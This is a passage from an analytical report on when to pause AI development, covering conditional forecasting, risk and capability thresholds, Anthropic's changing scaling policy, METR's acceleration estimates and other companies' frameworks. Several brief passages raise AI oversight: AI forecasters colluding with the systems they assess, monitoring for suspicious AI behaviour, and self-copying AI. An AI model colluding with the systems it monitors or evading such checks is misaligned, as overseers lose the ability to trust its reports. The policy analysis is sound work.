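The serious incident has by far the highest relative risk, but its net benefit is small whether a pause costs $100 billion or $150 billion, because it rarely happens and comes so late that a pause prevents little. The test score is the best trigger at the lower cost, but at the higher cost it sets off too many pauses to be worthwhile, and the trial becomes the best choice.

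### An informative event that comes too late

The million-deaths node had the highest average value of information (VOI) among the superforecasters, but it would be a poor trigger because it comes too late. Even after a million deaths, governments might have to wait up to two years for the panel's verdict on the world's response.

The node also can't work as a trigger for a pause, because it resolves "yes" only if the response it is supposed to start has been ineffective. If governments had agreed to pause AI development after a million deaths, and the pause had worked, the panel would find that the response had reduced the danger, and the node would resolve "no".

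Governments could drop the panel and set a lower death toll as the threshold. But the relative risk of 23 wouldn't apply to this new event, which would also happen much more often. In the 2026 expert panel survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. An event with a 70% chance of happening can't have a relative risk above about 1.4.

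The virus node would give much more notice, but superforecasters gave it a 39% chance on average, so it would also be far more likely to trigger a pause than the million-deaths node. Because the virus node's criteria don't mention AI, stricter control of laboratories might be a better response than a pause in AI development.

### Rapid progress, slow progress and a pause

Even a well-timed trigger is useful only if a pause would reduce the risk, and forecasts conditional on AI progress are easy to misread as estimates of that effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The eight-percentage-point difference is not an estimate of how much risk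 a pause would remove.

One reason is that something else may cause both rapid progress and catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may then be worse than usual after the party's victories, even if its policies do no damage. In AI, an intense race between companies could speed up progress and also make them careless about safety. These invented numbers reproduce the panel's two forecasts:

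| | Share of all futures | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Risk if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense race | 50% | 80% | 12% | 6% |
| No intense race | 50% | 20% | 2% | 1% |

Four-fifths of the futures with rapid progress have an intense race, so their average risk is 80% × 12% + 20% × 2%, or 10%. Only a fifth of the slow futures have one, so their average risk is 2%. If a government could slow progress in the rapid futures without changing how intense the race is, the risk there would fall to 80% × 6% + 20% × 1%, or 5%. The benefit would be five percentage points, which is less than the eight-point gap between the rapid and slow futures. Other hidden causes could make the benefit larger than the gap.

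Slow progress also isn't the same as a pause. Even in the panel's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the slowest scenario already describes something close to artificial general intelligence. Development continues on either reading. A pause that begins after a system reaches a dangerous threshold also leaves that system, the chips and the knowledge of how to build it in place, whereas if progress is slow, nobody may have built such a system yet.

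The scenarios describe progress only up to 2030, so the 2% includes futures in which progress speeds up later. The institute reports that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of the world's population, so the 10% already accounts for some responses. The decision rule needs the risk if nobody pauses, which could be higher.

A tree that estimated the benefit of a pause would need branches for:

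- conditions before the threshold, such as how intense the race is and how well developers protect their models
- whether a pause begins and whether rivals join it
- what developers do with the extra time
- how long the pause lasts and how quickly development resumes
- whether the harm happens, with and without a pause but with the same starting conditions

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. Forecasters can keep adding relevant variables until the action is the only difference between two branches. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. Forecasters should hold constant how intense the race was before the pause, but not whether rivals catch up during the pause, because catching up is one of the pause's effects and holding it constant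 would hide part of the downside.

Some surveys already ask how likely a harm is with and without action to prevent it. In MIT's survey, experts gave 18 of 24 areas of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed practical safeguards, only five areas stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%. This comes closer to estimating what action would achieve, but it covers a set of safeguards rather than a pause. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used a Delphi study of 24 US experts to look for the most promising policies, because the effectiveness of existing options was still uncertain.

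### Limits on capability and limits on risk

The decision rule depends on expected harm, and a capability threshold is only a proxy for that harm. Holden Karnofsky made an early case for capability triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). These triggers are attractive because developers take difficult and costly precautions only for models that pose the danger in question.

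The alternative is a risk threshold, which directly limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that AI must not raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They recommend that companies choose such a limit, use a model of the risk to work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds.

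Some argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds but harder to apply. A single risk limit for all domains would stop a company from accidentally tolerating far more danger from hacking than from biological threats. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk a new model poses is acceptable. But the company could still produce a low estimate to stay under the limit, and capability tests are much more reliable than estimates of harm.

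Limits from other industries would be very strict for AI. British regulators consider it unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances to carry a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. In the 2025 biology survey, experts thought that AI matching a team of virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic killing 100,000 people, which is 120 times that limit. The later panel's estimate of 0.2% for all human-caused outbreaks was still 20 times the limit, although much of that risk may have nothing to do with AI.

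Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to count only the risk that AI adds, but the right baseline for measuring that risk is unclear. If each company uses its rivals' systems as the baseline, each can claim to add very little risk while the total keeps growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express companies' capability thresholds as expected harm. They got furthest with hacking, although many of their inputs were their own illustrative guesses. Their model multiplies the added harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the system. The number is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower if only trusted users have access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the system. Two equally capable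 systems can therefore need different responses if they are released differently.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a number. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed a trigger based on whether a new model speeds up AI progress compared with the earlier trend, rather than trying to estimate harm. This avoids guessing how a catastrophe would happen, but the speed-up can only be measured once it is under way.

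In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes triggering a pause when the forecast risk of specific disasters is high enough. Abaluck argues that a capability trigger can come too late if systems become dangerous in ways that nobody is measuring. Several AI forecasters with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes would forecast the chance of these disasters over the next one to twelve months.

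These forecasts would assume that the company continues its current or planned work. Otherwise, forecasters who expected a pause to prevent the disaster would give a low estimate, which would then prevent the pause. Abaluck's proposal also has a rule for ending a pause, which is rare. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts comparing policies would be more relevant to a decision. A conditional forecast can show that some action is needed without showing which one. Companies could also hide information, and AI forecasters could collude with the systems they assess. The proposal would first require the AI forecasters to demonstrate their accuracy against humans, partly on more common events such as benchmark results and minor security failures.

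Setting the threshold is also difficult. Abaluck suggests that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but leaves the exact threshold to later work. Estimates in the second biology panel varied so much that, with a threshold near 1%, whether AI development stops could depend on which forecasters were chosen.

Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, and that still seems right. But the virology test shows that models can reach a capability threshold years early, and that reaching it can mean less than experts expected. Reaching a threshold should therefore usually prompt a quick new risk estimate, with temporary restrictions until it is finished. An automatic pause makes more sense when the harm could occur before anyone could make that estimate.

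### Responses short of a full stop

Many industries use two risk limits instead of one. Above the upper limit, regulators don't allow the activity. Between the limits, operators have to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth, a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable". In the British nuclear industry, the limits on the yearly risk of death for a member of the public are one in 10,000 and one in a million. Critics say the principle is vague, encourages harmful caution and holds back innovation.

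Crossing a lower threshold could require an AI company to tell its board or a regulator, or to let outsiders run further tests. Each threshold needs a definite action because, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues, thresholds are meaningful only when they are connected to decisions.

A safety margin sets the trigger below the level believed to be dangerous. In the invented example, the 2% risk might come from a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is. For a system known to be dangerous, the benefit of a pause would be 10% × 40% × $20 trillion, or $800 billion. If a pause costs $100 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance that the system is dangerous is above 12.5%, so a company that waits until that chance is above 50% will wait too long.

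Koessler and colleagues suggest larger margins for harms that are greater or irreversible. In the Dutch nuclear industry, for example, the maximum yearly probability allowed is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and one in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so the limit is 10,000 times lower for 100 times as many deaths.

Regulators could also limit the speed of development. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can learn about a technology's dangers by expanding it, which may be impossible to undo, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. A regulator limits how far the company can expand in each period and adjusts the limit as new information arrives.

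Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy has the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what else the company might learn or how much it cares about harm to others. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, which is an advantage over a promise that a government may not want to keep. However, the model has only one company, so it doesn't cover the risk that a rival ignores the limit. The regulator also needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous, and forecasters disagree about that.

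The effect of a pause also depends on what developers do during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable AI and safety research. A pause stops the danger from building stronger systems, but existing systems remain dangerous while people use them. If all the computing power goes to customers, the company learns nothing more about safety during the pause, and e in the decision rule would be much lower than for a pause spent on safety research.

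Gan tests whether a company can stay below a monthly limit on catastrophic risk without reaching any stage of development more than a year late. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and not from measurements:

- Without further safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times.
- Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the computing power goes to safety, which adds up to about 17 months.
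- The company has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and the 12-month delay.

The company can't meet both requirements if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a government can't know in advance whether a one-year pause would be long enough.

### Pausing too early or alone

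An early pause may use up time that would be more valuable later. Gan points out that safety research may become more productive as AI improves, and that findings made shortly before they are needed have less time to go out of date. But a late pause can't undo harm that has already happened. The best time to pause therefore depends on how quickly safety research improves compared with how quickly the danger grows.

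A pause can also deprive customers of AI services. In one of Gan's policies, the company puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. At the lowest research productivity for which this policy meets both requirements, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two. Someone who thinks the 75% is far too high could accept the model's logic and still reject the pause.

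A country or company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall after someone has demonstrated it, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More people can then afford a dangerous capability each year, even if the original developer has stopped.

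A pause can therefore increase risk if rivals don't join it. Suppose that the risk is 2% if the leader continues and 0.8% if everyone pauses, but rises to 2.4% if the leader pauses alone, because a less careful rival takes over. With a 30% chance that rivals join, the average risk after a pause is 1.92%. If the potential loss is $20 trillion, this reduction of 0.08 percentage points is worth $16 billion, far less than the pause's $100 billion cost. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance that rivals join is above about 56%.

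Supporters of a pause can reply that governments should try to raise that chance instead of treating it as fixed. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* favours a global ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, but also sees value in smaller measures. Limits on chip exports could slow rivals, and monitoring developers or hardware would show whom a later agreement has to cover. Weak regulations could also make warning signs more visible. This would help incident-based triggers, which can't fire if a company keeps the incident secret.

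## How companies and governments have used thresholds

In the invented power-grid tree, the forecaster gave a 50% chance that developers would pause once a system reached the threshold. Companies' written safety policies should make this probability easier to estimate. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers then wrote their own.

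### From a promise to pause to a plan

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

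In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic's policy by then described the abilities that would require ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests the company had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

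That revision also changed two triggers. The original policy had called for a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective computing power, between current models and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic replaced this with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities. It said its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence, and that more quantitative predictions might become necessary later (Anthropic, 2026). The second trigger was the threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching it had automatically required stronger safeguards, but would now lead to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the ability was less dangerous than it first thought, at least at the level it had chosen. In effect, it lowered its estimate of P(U | T), but it published no figure for the old or the new estimate.

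On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, it replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, justifies this by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is the same argument as in the previous section's example, where a pause by the leader alone raised the risk from 2% to 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of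 the effect or the chance that rivals would join a pause, and it acknowledges that the situation hasn't yet arisen.

Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
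| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A close race against a careless rival isn't covered. In that situation, a pause by one company would probably achieve the least, but the danger may also be the greatest. Anthropic also expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

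Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic no longer has to pass any fixed check before releasing a model, or to maintain the practical ability to pause. He argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company that only has to produce a convincing argument can always convince itself if the release matters enough. Nathan Calvin listed the new policy among Anthropic's failings because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism with examples of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It already had that freedom, which gives a forecaster much less to go on than a promise to pause would.

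Anthropic revised the policy eight times in its first three years. Anyone who used the 2023 text to forecast a pause should have allowed for revisions. Suppose a forecaster thought that Anthropic would be 90% likely to pause if the original promise still applied when a model reached the threshold, and 10% likely otherwise. With a 40% chance that the promise would last that long, the chance of a pause would be 40% × 90% + 60% × 10%, or 42%.

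### The threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic reached its threshold for automated AI research in November 2026. The threshold matters because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. There are two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

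- **Speed.** Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- **Cause.** It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
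- **Direction.** If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which is a ninefold increase in effective scale. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to double the rate, because progress may not rise in proportion to the work put in.

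Anthropic had trouble writing these criteria. Readers of version 3.0 noticed that its wording could refer to either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and the April revision settled on the pace. In July, Anthropic considered a case in which AI made research much faster but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace constant, and decided that this wouldn't count. Similar problems came up in the expert interviews, but here the company that would have to act on the criteria was also rewriting them.

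*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced how Anthropic's account changed that autumn, partly by comparing three versions of its filing for a stock market listing.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration by a factor of less than 2 |
| 26 October | Original filing | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
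| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress about 1.9 times as fast as before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

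The last two entries are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

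Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

On these figures, the condition about speed is a close call, since 2 is well inside the confidence interval. The choice of baseline could decide whether it is met. If AI was already making research 10% faster in the earlier period, 1.9 times that rate would be 2.09 times the rate without AI. The condition about cause is easier to meet. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which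 is surely a substantial part of a doubling. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. For the condition about direction, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

Even people with access to the private data disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures for that date implied a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that after the October assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra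 thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

The word "expect" in the criteria gives the company more time to act. Benchmark scores measure models that already exist, so a company that waited to observe a doubling would act after the faster research had begun. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would perform. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the statement).

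That is a good reason to withhold technical details but a weaker one to withhold the forecast. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Nobody will be able to score the forecast without a probability and a date, and a competitor would learn very little from those two numbers about how to train a model.

### What Anthropic had to do

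Meeting the threshold would have required Anthropic to delay development only in the situations described above, which depend on competitors. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October version that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but wouldn't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

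The policy does attach several forms of escalation to the threshold:

- ambitious research projects on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers
- records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
- systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies
- an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme
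- published reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic had started on some of these long before November. It had launched the security research projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. A trigger with enough lead time should work this way, since the precautions ought to be ready when the danger arrives. But it also means crossing the threshold changed less than the list suggests.

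Outside review is compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 doesn't. Since the November decision was about future models and the overall pace, the company could argue that the requirement hasn't yet taken effect. Outside review had already proved useful in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

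On 30 November, Anthropic went further than its policy required. Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

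Postponing training is a pause, though a short one. Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise to pause in February, then paused in November without being required to. A forecaster who relied on the policy's wording would have been too confident of a pause in 2023 and perhaps too doubtful of one in 2026. The episode is weak evidence about a longer pause, which would cost far more and give rivals more time to catch up.

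The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended. If a company produced a new generation of models every 60 days and needed the latest one to build the next, waiting 14 days would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and cut the pace by about a fifth, while waiting 60 days would halve the pace. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older models while they waited.

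### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. For AI research, Critical means either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection.

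OpenAI's threshold for a pause was a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold for milder measures was a twofold one. Which design is better depends on how much danger arises between the two speeds, and neither company has published an estimate of that.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, one of these covers AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model can reach a critical level between rounds of tests. Choosing an alert threshold requires a forecast of how much a model could improve in that time.

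Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers who sign the safety chapter must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other developers, but they must explain their assumptions. These estimates supply the dates in a forecasting tree, which are already its best-tested part, but not the probability of harm after a model exceeds that tier. A probability distribution would be much more useful than a single date, because a regulator could score it later and plan for the earlier part of the range.

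### When governments step in

LEAP forecast a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Someone who held these views and saw no restriction by 2028 should then give a one-in-three chance of one by 2030, since 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points fall in that period.

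Forecasters who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. They also pointed to powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which were due to take effect in August 2026. Forecasters who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can release it.

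The US directive of 12 June 2026 on foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. It still partly supports both groups of forecasters, since the government acted sooner than the late group might have expected, but after release, as that group said governments tend to do.

The 50% is also a forecast of P(R), the chance of a restriction, whereas a tree needs P(R | T), the chance of a restriction if a system reaches a particular threshold. Suppose governments would restrict a release only after a system had reached some dangerous threshold. If the threshold has a 60% chance of being reached by 2030, the 50% implies that governments would act in 83% of the cases where it is reached. If that chance is 90%, they would act in only 56%. Researchers could find out which figure is closer to forecasters' views by asking the question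 again, this time on the condition that a system reaches the threshold.

Restricting a model's release would also do little to stop it from accelerating AI research, because that acceleration comes from developers using their models internally. A company that couldn't sell its newest model could still use it to build the next one.

### What a shared limit could measure

AI companies could also agree on a series of limits on their systems' capabilities. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The companies would need a common measure of capability, possibly perplexity.

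Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability for each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

The part in brackets is a sum of logarithmic scores, so perplexity measures how well the model forecasts text. A model that always gives the correct word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 12.5%, its perplexity falls to 8. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

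An agreement of this kind would address the problem of one company pausing alone, because every company that signed would face the same limit. Perplexity also takes little compute to measure, and developers can track it during training, long before release. The developers would need to agree on a text that none of their models had already seen.

Perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, and a company could game it, for example by making its model worse at predicting the test passages. A limit on perplexity could also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

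That would be a serious problem for a trigger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks. A perplexity limit would then encourage companies to improve their models in ways it doesn't measure, and any estimate of the risk at a given perplexity would go out of date as training methods changed. Broad benchmark indexes such as the one METR used are closer to the abilities that matter, but 1.4 and 1.9 are both estimates from such an index, so agreeing on an index wouldn't end arguments about whether a company had reached a limit.

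### Whether anyone used a conditional forecast

None of these companies has published a conditional forecast as the basis for a trigger. Anthropic explains its thresholds by describing how harm could occur. It doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe before or after a model reaches any of them, or estimate how much its planned response would reduce that probability. The decision rule in the previous section requires all three numbers.

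The closest attempt for the research threshold is METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study on what might follow if AI automated AI research. METR ran it because people disagreed about how to interpret tests of this ability. Some economic models predict that many years of progress could fit into months, while sceptics doubt the effects would be so dramatic. They disagree about the branch after the threshold, and measuring the speed of research more precisely wouldn't settle that.

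METR's review of the August risk report informs this branch, although it gives no probabilities. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. On that view, the threshold is an early warning, and a new risk assessment makes more sense than an automatic pause. But a company needs an estimate of how fast the risk will rise to know how quickly it must finish that assessment.

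In biology, a company's trigger matches a published estimate more closely. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Righetti's model covers a similar group and estimates a sevenfold rise in the risk of a deliberate epidemic if AI raises science graduates' success rate in the laboratory by ten percentage points. Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections to this danger and plans to maintain or improve them. But it hasn't put a number on "significantly", so nobody outside the company can tell whether a ten-point rise, or a much smaller one, would meet its threshold.
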